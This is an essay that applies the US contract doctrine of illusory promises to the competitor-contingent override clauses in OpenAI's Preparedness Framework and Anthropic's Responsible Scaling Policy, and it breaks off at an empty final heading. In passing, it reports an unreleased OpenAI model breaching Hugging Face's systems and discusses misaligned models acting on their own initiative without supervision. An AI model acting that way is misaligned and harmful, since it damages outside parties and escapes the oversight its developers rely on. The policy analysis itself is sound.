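# Override Clauses Triggered by Outside Events and the Illusory Promise Rule in AI Safety Commitments

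## What an illusory promise is and why override clauses raise the question

An illusory promise is worded as a promise but leaves performance entirely to the speaker's choice, so it is not binding under United States contract law. Most of the cases concern sales, leases and jobs, but the doctrine also bears on safety frameworks, the documents in which AI developers say which dangerous capabilities they test for and which safeguards they will apply. Some frameworks contain an override clause, which lets the developer relax or drop a stated safety commitment. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published override clauses that refer to what rival developers do.

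A developer can use an unconditioned override whenever it wishes, but can use a conditioned override only after a stated event, called the trigger, such as a competitor releasing a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Whether that difference has any legal effect depends on a few ideas from contract law, and on the book where American lawyers usually look them up.

### The Restatement (Second) of Contracts

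American contract law is mostly common law, which judges develop case by case, and it varies by state. Lawyers who want a general statement of it tend to start with the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a numbered set of rules with commentary published by the American Law Institute. H2O's *Restatement (2d) of Contracts 347*, a page in an open online casebook, describes the Institute as an organization of judges, legal academics and practitioners founded in 1923. The Institute published the first Restatement of Contracts in 1932. It began work on the second in 1962 and adopted it in May 1979, according to von Mehren's *Robert Braucher and the Restatement (Second) of Contracts*. Robert Braucher, a Harvard law professor, was the first Reporter, or lead drafter, and did roughly half the work before he left for the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court in 1971. E. Allan Farnsworth, a law professor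 at Columbia, succeeded him and finished it.

The American Law Institute is a private body, so it cannot make law and does not claim to. It describes its Restatements as addressed mainly to courts (American Law Institute, 2025), and its drafters write them in the voice of a judge announcing a rule, without the commands of a statute. Courts follow them by choice, and very often. Balganesh (2022), in *Relying on Restatements*, counted nearly 10,000 citations to the various Restatements across American courts. He thinks judges have become too comfortable with them and now read the text as if a legislature had passed it. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing separately in a 2015 Supreme Court case, similarly warned that modern Restatements "must be used with caution."

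State courts also adopt the Restatement selectively. The American Law Institute's *The Institute in the Courts* (2017) lists three state supreme courts that adopted particular sections of the contracts Restatement in 2015. Alaska adopted the section on incapacity, Nevada adopted a provision on mistake, and Vermont adopted the sections on duress except for the parts on physical compulsion, which did not fit its existing law. So a Restatement rule is good evidence of how a court will probably treat an AI developer's commitment, but the law of the particular state decides the case.

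The Restatement's parts are also ranked, with the "black letter" rules first, then the comments explaining them, then the Reporter's own notes. Its plainest remark on illusory promises is in a comment to section 77, so in theory it carries less weight than a rule, although Balganesh observes that courts all too commonly read comments as closely as the black letter.

### Promise, consideration and condition

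Section 1 of the Restatement defines a contract as a promise, or set of promises, that the law will enforce or recognize as a duty. Section 2 defines a promise as a display of intention to act or refrain from acting in a specified way, made so as to "justify a promisee in understanding that a commitment has been made." The promisor makes the promise, and the promisee receives it.

The test concerns what the promisor displayed, not what the promisor privately meant. *Contracts in United States Common Law* (Davis, 2017), a set of course materials, gives the example of a buyer who signs a contract for a condominium in the honest belief that he is only reserving it. His signature commits him because the law looks at his conduct as a reasonable person would see it and doesn't require a real meeting of minds. Likewise, an AI company's executives may sincerely intend to keep every safeguard in their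 framework, but a court would ask what a reasonable reader could take from its words, including any override clause.

American law does not usually enforce a promise without consideration, which is whatever the promisor bargains for and receives in exchange. Under Section 71 of the Restatement, consideration can be an act, a decision to refrain from acting, a change in legal relations, or a return promise. Verkerke's *Collaborative Teaching Materials for Contracts* introduces the idea through *Hamer v. Sidway*, which New York's highest court decided in 1891. An uncle promised his nephew $5,000 if he gave up drinking, tobacco, swearing, and playing cards or billiards for money until he turned 21. The nephew did so, but after the uncle died, his executor refused to pay, arguing that abstinence had only benefited the nephew and he had therefore lost nothing. The court ruled for the nephew. He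 had given up his legal right to smoke and drink for several years because of the promise, and that was sufficient consideration whether or not it improved his health.

In many business contracts, neither side has done anything yet on the day of signing, so each side's promise is the consideration for the other's. Illusory promises cause the most trouble in these contracts because if one promise is empty, the other party has received nothing for its own, and both promises fail.

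A condition is an event on which a duty depends. It may have to occur before the duty begins, or its occurrence may bring the duty to an end. H2O's *Illusory Promises*, from the same casebook platform, explains the difference a condition can make with three offers to sell a car for $500:

- "I'll sell you my car if I feel like it" commits the seller to nothing, since the sale depends on his mood.
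- "I'll sell you my car if I mow the lawn tomorrow" is "probably" illusory too, since he decides whether to mow.
- "I will sell you my car if it rains tomorrow" is a valid promise, since he has no say over the weather.

These offers differ in whether the seller controls the outcome, not in how uncertain it is. Nobody knows whether it will rain, and the buyer may well end up without a car, but the seller cannot control the rain and must sell if it comes. The lawn example is harder to classify, and the casebook is right to hedge it. It names a definite event, so it looks like a condition, but the seller can bring that event about or prevent it as he likes. Avoiding the sale does restrict him somewhat, since he has to leave his grass uncut. An override clause that names a trigger could resemble either the rain or the lawn.

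In the casebook's example, rain starts the seller's duty, whereas the trigger in an override clause ends or loosens the developer's duty. The equivalent offer would be "I will sell you my car unless it rains tomorrow." The same logic applies because the seller still cannot create his own excuse.

### How much choice is too much

Almost every contract leaves some choice to the people who have to perform it, so the illusory promise rule has to specify how much choice is too much. In *The Law of Contracts*, a major American treatise of the early twentieth century, Williston wrote that a promisor who keeps an unlimited right to decide later what to do, or how much of it, has in effect promised nothing. The idea is much older than American law, and Williston traces it in a footnote to a maxim in the Roman Digest that no promise can stand if it depends on the promisor's will.

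His examples show how little a promise needs to be enforceable. An agreement to pay whatever wages the employer wishes is invalid, but an agreement to pay the wages the employer considers "right and proper" is valid because the employer must then make a good-faith estimate. Courts refused to enforce a promise to do without a railroad switch for as long as the promisor pleased, and a promise that a daughter would "be noticed" in a will. They did enforce a promise to deliver as many railroad ties as the promisor could, because the amount, though uncertain, depended on his ability rather than his inclination.

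Williston also distinguished two defects that often occur together. An illusory promise may be too vague for a court to know what to enforce. It may also be clear but leave the promisor free to do as it pleases, which gives the other side nothing in return for its own promise. Safety frameworks can be quite detailed about thresholds, tests and security measures, so vagueness is not always the problem, but technical detail does not cure the second defect.

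### An unlimited exit: *Miami Coca-Cola v. Orange Crush*

The standard example of a free exit comes from a dispute over a soft drink license. In February 1922 the Orange Crush company gave the Miami Coca-Cola Bottling Company a perpetual, exclusive license to make, bottle and sell its orange drink in Dade and Broward counties, Florida. Orange Crush agreed to supply the concentrate at stated prices and to do some advertising. The bottler agreed to buy a specified quantity of concentrate, keep up a bottling plant, solicit orders and build up sales. But the bottler could cancel at any time by written notice, while Orange Crush could cancel only if the bottler broke the terms.

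About a year later, after the bottler had bought concentrate and begun production, Orange Crush said it would no longer honor the agreement. The bottler sued in federal court to make Orange Crush perform. Judge Call dismissed the case in *Miami Coca-Cola Bottling Co. v. Orange-Crush Co.* (1923), and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal.

In *Miami Coca-Cola Bottling Co. v. Orange Crush Co.*, Judge Bryan (1924) reasoned for the appeals court that the parties had exchanged a promise for a promise, and that the bottler "did not promise to do anything, and could at any time cancel the contract." The agreement therefore lacked mutuality, the older term for the requirement that either both sides be bound or neither. He accepted that Orange Crush might owe damages for the period in which the parties had performed, but it owed nothing for the future. The bottler also could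 not enforce the license as a continuing option, because an option needs its own consideration and the bottler had given none.

The bottler, which was free to leave the contract, brought the suit and lost because that freedom had released Orange Crush. Call's opinion also covers the reverse situation, which is closer to that of someone trying to hold an AI developer to a safety commitment. If Orange Crush had sued the bottler, he wrote, the bottler could have sent its notice as soon as the application reached the court and immediately ended all contractual relations. Bryan made much the same point about court orders generally, writing that judges will not compel performance when one party has the power to nullify the order.

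Neither judge gave any weight to the written notice requirement, presumably because sending a letter takes almost no effort. A court today might examine that requirement more closely, particularly if the bottler had to wait some weeks before leaving. Even so, later decisions have cited the case, including one from a Florida appeals court in 2007, according to the legal database vLex.

### The baseline, and the question

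An AI developer is in the bottler's position if its framework describes, even in great detail, the safeguards it will apply to a dangerous model but lets the company change any of this whenever it likes. That is an unconditioned override, and under the reasoning in *Miami Coca-Cola* the commitment by itself contains no promise about the future. If a customer sued over the removal of a safeguard, the developer could defeat the suit by using its right to change the framework, as Call imagined the bottler could do if Orange Crush sued. Williston reached the same result for agreements "subject to alterations," which he said create no contract. The developer may still keep every safeguard, and the document may accurately describe what the company does now, but it gives nobody a contractual right to have the company continue doing it.

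A promise might not be illusory if the promisor's exit is limited. In the Orange Crush license, the bottler could leave at will, but Orange Crush could leave only after the bottler breached. Both judges found the defect in the bottler's exit, and neither suggested that Orange Crush's exit made its own promises illusory. Williston cites a closer parallel, in which a court enforced a doctor's agreement not to practice in one locality unless "unforeseen circumstances" forced him to resume practice there. Like a safety commitment with an override clause, the agreement was a promise to refrain from something unless certain outside events occurred.

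Neither example matches an AI override clause exactly. The doctor needed circumstances that forced him to practice, whereas a rival's release of a dangerous model does not force an AI developer to do anything; it only makes holding back more expensive. The bottler's breach was committed by the other party to Orange Crush's contract, whereas a rival developer is not a party to any agreement between an AI company and its customers. Still, in both examples the promisor could not leave merely because it wanted to. The question is whether an override clause that depends on an outside event restrains an AI developer in the same way, making its safety commitment a real promise until the event happens.

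A lawyer would begin with the exact wording a developer has published, then ask whether the developer has promised anything to a particular person in exchange for something. If so, sections 76 and 77 of the Restatement govern whether the condition keeps the promise from being illusory. The lawyer would then check whether the trigger is really outside the developer's control, who decides that it has occurred, and whether a general power to amend the framework makes the condition pointless. The last questions are what a claim for breach would be worth and what uses the clause may have if there is no contract.

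## The competitor clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks

OpenAI and Anthropic both make safety commitments that depend on what rival developers do, but in opposite ways. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival goes ahead with a dangerous model under weaker protections. Since February 2026, Anthropic has listed stricter duties that it takes on only if its rivals are far behind or are being careful themselves. Anthropic calls these "competitor-contingent commitments," a name that also fits OpenAI's clause.

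### The duties that OpenAI's clause relaxes

OpenAI's override clause is section 4.3 of its *Preparedness Framework*, in the version dated April 15, 2025. The framework sets a High and a Critical threshold in each of three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, for instance by helping someone with only basic technical training make a known biological weapon. It reaches the Critical threshold if it opens a route with no precedent. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

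OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For Critical models, this commitment also covers development. In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet determined which safeguards would be enough for a Critical model, so it said it would halt further development until it had. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

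### The trigger and "rigorously confirm"

Section 4.3 applies only if another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability in one of the three areas, without safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has committed to.

A rival that trained a dangerous model and kept it in-house behind poor security would also trigger the clause, though *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the same day, mentions only releases. The clause compares the rival's safeguards with those OpenAI has promised, which may be weaker than the ones it actually runs. A rival that matches the promise therefore does not trigger the clause, even if OpenAI does more.

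This comparison is hard to apply at the Critical level, because in April 2025 OpenAI had promised to halt development but had not promised any particular safeguards. A rival that kept developing a Critical model would be doing what OpenAI had said it would not do. But section 4.3 lets OpenAI adjust "the level of safeguards," and it is doubtful that a halt counts as a safeguard whose level can be adjusted.

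OpenAI must also be able to "rigorously confirm" that the scenario has occurred, but it sets out no procedure and names no outside party to judge. The phrase presumably rules out acting on a rumor. Beyond that, its effect depends on what OpenAI can find out. OpenAI could test a rival's released model and try to get past its protections against misuse. It would have a much harder time assessing an unreleased model, or a rival's defenses against theft, which outsiders rarely see. So although the trigger also covers unreleased models, the confirmation requirement probably limits it to released ones most of the time.

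It is also unclear what OpenAI has to confirm. OpenAI writes in its framework that the rival's conduct "could significantly increase the baseline risk" of severe harm. Read literally, that sentence only explains the clause, and OpenAI would have to confirm just the conduct. In its announcement, however, OpenAI wrote that it would first confirm "that the risk landscape has actually changed." That is harder to show, because a carelessly released model may change the risk very little if few people can use it. Anyone who wanted to hold OpenAI to the stricter reading could cite the announcement.

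### The three limits on any adjustment

Once OpenAI has confirmed the scenario, it "could adjust accordingly" the safeguards it requires in that capability area. The word "could" means it may also leave them unchanged. Because the clause applies only to that area, a rival's carelessness with a biology model would not justify relaxing OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI also accepts three limits on any adjustment.

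OpenAI must assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This refers to total risk in the world, so the clause allows OpenAI's own model to become more dangerous as long as the total hardly rises. The assessment excludes harms below the severe threshold, although OpenAI handles many of them under other policies.

It must publicly acknowledge that it is making the adjustment. The wording does not require it to name the rival, list the safeguards it has changed, or give advance notice. The acknowledgment requirement is still the easiest limit for an outsider to check, since a secret adjustment would plainly break it.

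Finally, OpenAI must keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to validate that claim. It says the purpose is to avoid a race to the bottom on safety. This limit leaves OpenAI with a duty even after it has used the override, but the size of the duty depends on the rival. If the rival's safeguards are only slightly weaker, OpenAI can weaken its own only slightly. If the rival releases a model with no safeguards, almost any safeguard is more protective, and the limit on overall risk has to provide nearly all the constraint.

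If every developer adopted section 4.3, each could lower its safeguards only to a level just above the least careful developer's. Safeguards would therefore not fall indefinitely, but the least careful developer would set the level for all the others.

### Rivals' deployments as "baseline risk" in section 4.2

OpenAI can also take rivals into account in a much less visible way. Section 4.2 lists what the Safety Advisory Group considers when it judges whether the safeguards for a particular deployment are sufficient. The list includes the model's capability, the threats, the strength of the safeguards, and the "baseline risk from other deployments," which the group assesses by reviewing other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and any public evidence of their safeguards.

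The conditions in section 4.3 don't apply to section 4.2. The group doesn't have to confirm that a rival has been careless, and OpenAI doesn't have to announce that the baseline affected the result or keep its safeguards above the rival's level. Suppose a rival has already released a model that gives novices real help with a biological weapon. Under section 4.3, OpenAI could lower its required safeguards, subject to the three limits. Under section 4.2, the group could keep the requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and conclude that weaker safeguards meet it because the rival's model already poses the same danger.

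OpenAI might answer that section 4.3 is the specific rule for lowering safeguards, so the group cannot use the general list to get around it. That reading is reasonable, but it would be stronger if OpenAI had said so or had limited the baseline to cases where it makes the group more cautious. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the baseline should make the group more or less cautious.

### Why a rival's conduct might justify weaker safeguards

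In Section 4.3, headed "Marginal risk," OpenAI writes that a rival's conduct could limit how far OpenAI's own safeguards reduce risk. For example, if OpenAI blocks requests for help with a certain kind of cyberattack and a rival then releases an equally capable model that answers them, an attacker whom OpenAI turns away can use the rival's model. OpenAI's block would then prevent fewer attacks but still have drawbacks, including refusals of harmless requests.

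Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of OpenAI's newer monitoring at about 20% of compute. A rival that skipped such monitoring would save that compute, and the limits in section 4.3 have to withstand the temptation to do the same.

The argument works for misuse by outsiders, who can choose between suppliers. It works badly for the framework's other danger, a misaligned model that causes harm on its own initiative. If a rival runs a misaligned model without supervision, OpenAI's unsupervised model is just as dangerous as before and adds to the total risk. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment when it deploys a High cybersecurity model internally on a large scale, and section 4.3 does not exempt them from the competitor clause. The limit on overall risk would have to exclude such cases, if OpenAI applied it properly.

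Ten adjustments, by OpenAI or by anyone else with a similar clause, might also change the overall risk a good deal even if each one alone barely changes it. OpenAI has to assess only the effect of its own adjustment.

### Whether section 4.3 is still in force

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. One of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a different model, Astra, seemed close to the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company presented the new measures as part of a general tightening of its standards, and that its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, also spoke of preparing for similar developments outside OpenAI.

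On September 1, OpenAI rated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra*, its first model at that level. It used the existing framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement. In section 4.4, the company had written that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. This was an expectation rather than a promise, so a developer's choice of verb can determine whether it has made a commitment.

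The press does not seem to have reported a finished rewrite by early December 2026, so section 4.3 is probably still in force, but it is worth checking OpenAI's site for a newer version before relying on its wording. The promised tightening does not indicate whether OpenAI will keep the clause, because it could tighten its standards generally and still keep a right to relax them when a rival is careless.

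### Anthropic's earlier note and the February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once had a provision similar to OpenAI's. Versions 2.0 to 2.2, in force from October 2024 to February 2026, included a note about lowering Anthropic's safeguards if a competitor went ahead without them.

Anthropic replaced the whole policy on February 24, 2026. The introduction to version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the old policy as a commitment to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same." That fairly describes the old policy's main commitment, but the note had qualified that commitment.

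Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem, because the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one company stopped to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the company that stopped could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

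Anthropic split its commitments into plans that it expects to carry out whatever anyone else does and recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. The two differ most for AI that automates AI research. At that stage, Anthropic plans, among other things, to log all critical development activity and have AI search the logs for threats, to run ambitious security research projects, and to publish risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. Its recommendation to the industry is far more demanding. A developer should make a strong argument that neither a leading state nor a malicious insider with full access, up to the chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe.

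### The three scenarios in Appendix A

The policy mentions competitors again in Appendix A, which describes situations in which Anthropic will go beyond its own plans. This paragraph uses the wording of version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 8, 2026.

Under its framework, if Anthropic has developed, or will imminently develop, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its industry recommendations. It will also delay development and deployment as needed. This duty takes clear evidence to start, but it ends as soon as Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.

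Anthropic commits to match or exceed its competitors' overall reduction of risk, using its best efforts to determine what that is, and to delay until it can. This duty applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If even one of those competitors cannot make that argument, the duty does not arise.

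In the **general upleveling** scenario, Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard than its own, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything. This scenario is probably the easiest of the three to meet, because one competitor is enough and the model doesn't have to be highly capable. Anthropic also promises the least in it.

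Anthropic concedes in the same appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will then have to use its best judgment. The evidence standards make this more serious. OpenAI may relax its safeguards only after rigorous confirmation, so it has to keep them when the facts about rivals are unclear, whereas Anthropic takes on a duty only when it has strong evidence and may therefore do without the duty in the same circumstances.

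Appendix A also imposes no duty to delay when several companies are close to building highly capable models and at least one of them is careless, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and its competitors don't all have strong safety measures. Section 4.3 covers the same situation, and it still requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the careless rival. Anthropic has its own plans, which don't depend on other companies, but Appendix A adds no minimum level of protection to them.

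| Clause | What has to happen | How sure the developer must be | Effect on the developer | Limit or end point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, section 4.3 | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Must "rigorously confirm" it | May lower required safeguards in that area | No meaningful rise in overall risk; public acknowledgement; stays more protective than the rival and shares information to show it |
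| OpenAI, section 4.2 | No trigger | Reviews rivals' deployments and public evidence of their safeguards | May count rivals' risk when judging whether safeguards suffice | Safeguards must still "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Anthropic, in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no competitor soon will | Clear evidence about competitors | Must make a strong safety argument and delay as needed | Ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
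| Anthropic, competitors have strong safety measures | All competitors at that level can show that catastrophic risk is contained | Strong evidence | Must match or exceed their risk reduction and delay as needed | Best efforts to judge what competitors do |
| Anthropic, general upleveling | A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Strong evidence | Must make a significant effort to match it | No duty to delay |

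### "Highly capable" and the November 2026 determination

Two of the three scenarios depend on the phrase "highly capable," which Anthropic intends to correspond to its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic has revised that threshold more than once. In version 3.0, a model met it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In April 2026, the company clarified that it meant the pace of AI progress as a whole, not the productivity of its researchers, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026).

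Under version 3.4, the threshold can be met in two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the rate it would see without significant help from AI, and the doubling is plausibly due in large part to automation. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold increase in effective scale, a doubled year brings an 81-fold increase. The threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress is steady or slowing, a case the earlier wording had left open.

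On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. The company based this determination on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models," according to the amended prospectus quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

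In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, although it agreed that the models of that date posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR, which had seen an unredacted report, calculated that Anthropic's figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, just short of double. Most of the researchers involved, at both organizations, still leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

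If the threshold does correspond to the phrase "highly capable," the determination may satisfy the first half of the lead scenario. This is uncertain because the scenario refers to a model that Anthropic has developed or will "imminently" develop, while the company based its determination on the pace of research and, according to Zinner, did not say which future models it had in mind or when it expected them. The second half concerns competitors' models, so a finding about Anthropic's own progress cannot establish whether it is met.

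On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next flagship model, the first and most expensive stage of building it, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that he attributed the delay to a need for stronger safeguards, not to any incident, and said that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with progress by January. This looks like the kind of delay that the lead scenario would require. But Amodei's own essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), describes the company's steps as voluntary and unilateral, which suggests that he wasn't invoking Appendix A. Anthropic had made clear in version 3.1 that it may pause whenever it thinks fit, whether or not a scenario applies.

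Zinner was still treating version 3.4 as the current policy on November 12. A week earlier, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish had promised a report within weeks on where the company stands relative to the policy, in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That report would be the natural place for Anthropic to say which scenarios, if any, it thinks apply.

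### Criticism of Anthropic's rewrite

Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included the rewrite in a public list of complaints about Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the list. Calvin objects that version 3 abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. He also quotes Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place."

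Calvin is mostly right about the text. Under the old policy, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, and its rivals mattered only through the note. Under the new one, it has a duty to delay only if it is clearly ahead or its competitors are all careful. The comment about second place fits the case where Anthropic is ahead uncomfortably well, because the duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, and a long enough delay could bring that about. But the old commitment was less absolute than Calvin's summary implies, and Anthropic still has a list of plans it expects to carry out regardless of what others do.

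Amodei replied to Calvin with a list of his own, including a delay to the Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Thezvi accepts that these choices cost Anthropic a good deal, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced the decision in several cases. Amodei's examples are also evidence of Anthropic's choices, whereas Calvin was complaining about its binding commitments.

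The two sides differ most on whether a careful developer does more good by staying at the frontier than by stopping. Amodei defends staying with an argument he calls the "Race to the Top." He argues that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, recruits and sometimes customers choose the company for that reason, and other companies copy the practice to compete. He says he asked new employees to tell the companies they had turned down which practice persuaded them, and that those companies nearly always became more interested in it. This is his own recollection, he has an interest in the matter, and the other companies may have had their own reasons. He also concedes that the effect is strongest when Anthropic leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

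Anthropic's scenarios follow from the view that good practice spreads by imitation. On that view, it makes sense to promise to match a competitor's better safeguards and to go furthest when every competitor is careful. This approach works less well when one competitor doesn't care about safety, and by November Amodei was asking for legislation to deal with that case. UA.News quotes him as saying that the only way to ensure widespread compliance "is to enshrine it in law."

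## Checking that there is a promise to someone in exchange for something

Until there is a law of the kind Amodei wants, anyone who tries to enforce a safety framework under contract law has to show that the developer promised them something and received something in exchange, before any question about the trigger arises. An outside trigger can limit a developer's freedom to abandon a promise, but it doesn't show that the developer made the promise to anyone or got anything in return. If the seller in H2O's rain example had written his offer in a diary, he still couldn't have controlled the weather, but nobody could have sued him for the car.

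Lawyers often confuse whether the developer's words are a promise at all, which depends on section 2 of the Restatement, with whether the claimant gave consideration for the promise, which depends on section 71. Section 77, the usual citation for illusory promises, covers only whether a promise that leaves the promisor a choice can be consideration for the other side's promise. The court decided *Miami Coca-Cola* on that point.

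When someone sues an AI developer over a safeguard, the claimant wants to enforce the developer's promise, so a court has to examine what the claimant gave. A customer who has paid, or an employee who has done the work, has given a performance, and section 77 doesn't apply to it because that section concerns only promises. That claimant still has to show that the developer's words were a promise and that the payment or work was given in exchange for it. A developer's promise could also pass section 77 and still be no use to a claimant who gave nothing.

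### Promises, forecasts and permissions

A comment to section 2 groups illusory promises with mere statements of intention, since neither justifies anyone in counting on performance. The court in *Andreoli v. Brown* quoted a similar comment from the first Restatement, which describes an apparent promise that "makes performance optional with the promisor."

An outside trigger may keep a commitment from being an illusory promise, but only if the rest of the sentence is a promise. "We intend to keep this safeguard unless a rival drops its own" has an outside trigger but only states a plan.

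Both frameworks mix promises with weaker statements, and the verb is usually the quickest way to tell them apart.

| Wording | Source | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| "We won't deploy these very capable models until we've built safeguards" | OpenAI, introduction | Promise |
| "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed" | Anthropic, Appendix A | Promise that depends on a scenario |
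| "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | Anthropic, section 3 | Promise with a date |
| "We will make a significant effort" | Anthropic, Appendix A | Promise of effort, not of a result |
| "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework" | OpenAI, section 4.4 | Forecast |
| "We expect to continuously meet the criteria" | Anthropic, section 1 | Forecast, which Anthropic qualifies by saying it cannot make guarantees |
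| "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" | OpenAI, section 4.3 | Permission to itself |
| "We aspire to advance the latter" | Anthropic, introduction | Aspiration |

OpenAI's forecast proved wrong when the company rated Astra as Critical under the April 2025 version, but a wrong forecast is not a breach of contract. If OpenAI had written "we will update this Framework before any model reaches Critical capability," the same events would look like a broken promise, and the next question would be whether anyone had given something in exchange for it.

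Section 4.3 only gives OpenAI a permission, so a claimant would sue on the commitment not to deploy High models without sufficient safeguards. If OpenAI relied on section 4.3 as an excuse, the claimant would try to show that the company had not met the section's conditions.

A court would consider the context as well as the verb. OpenAI's instruction to "halt further development" of Critical models appears in a table column headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines," and OpenAI could argue that the column is guidance for its own staff. Anthropic describes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate published plan for improving its safeguards, as "not hard commitments." That disclaimer probably defeats any contract claim based on the Roadmap, but it might help a claim based on Appendix A, because a company that labels some statements as soft gives readers reason to treat the others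 as firm.

Anthropic also calls the whole policy a "voluntary framework." Under section 21 of the Restatement, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Formation*, a contract can exist even if the promisor didn't intend legal consequences, but a promisor who shows an intention that the promise "shall not affect legal relations" may prevent one. "Voluntary" is weak evidence of that intention, because people enter nearly all contracts voluntarily and Anthropic may mean only that no statute required it to write the policy. A statement that the policy gives nobody any legal rights would be much stronger evidence.

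### How a published policy can become a contract

Employers have often had to defend claims based on documents they considered mere policy. A well-known example is the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Pine River State Bank v. Mettille* (1983). Richard Mettille joined a small-town bank as a loan officer in April 1978, under an oral agreement that had no fixed term and that either side could end at any time. Late that year the bank gave its employees a printed handbook, which its president had based on a model he received at a bankers' seminar.

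In September 1979, state examiners found errors in the bank's loan files. The bank reviewed 85 files, decided that 58 had serious errors, and traced 57 of those to Mettille. It fired him the day he returned from sick leave, without following the disciplinary steps in the handbook. A jury awarded him $27,675, and the trial judge deducted what he owed the bank on two loans.

The court upheld the award, but it did not treat the whole handbook as a contract. It held that a section headed "Job Security," which praised the stability of jobs in banking, was only a general statement of policy. The "Disciplinary Policy," however, listed reprimands, a possible suspension and finally discharge, and stated that if an employee broke a company policy, "the following procedure will apply." The court read this as a definite offer, which the bank had communicated by handing out the handbook. Mettille accepted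 by staying at work when he was free to leave, and his continued work was also the consideration. The bank got a more stable and presumably more productive workforce in return.

The bank's president testified that he had never meant the handbook to be part of anyone's contract, but the court went by outward conduct rather than private intention. The bank also argued that it should not be bound when Mettille could quit whenever he liked. The court rejected this argument, which resembles the one that freed Orange Crush, and called the old idea of mutuality widely discredited. The two results are easier to reconcile than they seem, because the Orange Crush bottler wanted future performance and had given only an empty promise for it, whereas Mettille had already given the bank his work.

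Whether the promise was communicated also matters. The court distinguished an earlier Minnesota case in which a promise not to dismiss employees without good cause appeared only in a "control copy" of the employer's policies. The employer had left the promise out of the manuals it gave to staff, so it was a guide for supervisors and not an offer. An AI developer could make the same argument about an internal safety procedure, but not about a framework published on its website.

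The Minnesota court applied *Pine River* again in February 2021 in *Hall v. City of Plainview*, a dispute over a former city employee's unused paid time off. The court found the time-off policy detailed enough to create a contract despite general language in the handbook's introduction, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's note *Minnesota Supreme Court Rules That Handbook Policies Can Be Contractual Notwithstanding Disclaimer*. Taft's *When is Your Employee Handbook a Contract?* reports that the vote was 5–2 and that the majority called its decision "fact specific" and acknowledged that courts elsewhere had reached varying results.

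Under *Hall*, a vague general disclaimer may not cancel a specific promise later in the same document, so a claimant has a reasonable response to the word "voluntary" on the first page of Anthropic's policy. *Hall* does not help against a specific disclaimer attached to the promise itself, such as Anthropic's statement that it "cannot commit" to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own.

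### What each possible claimant gave

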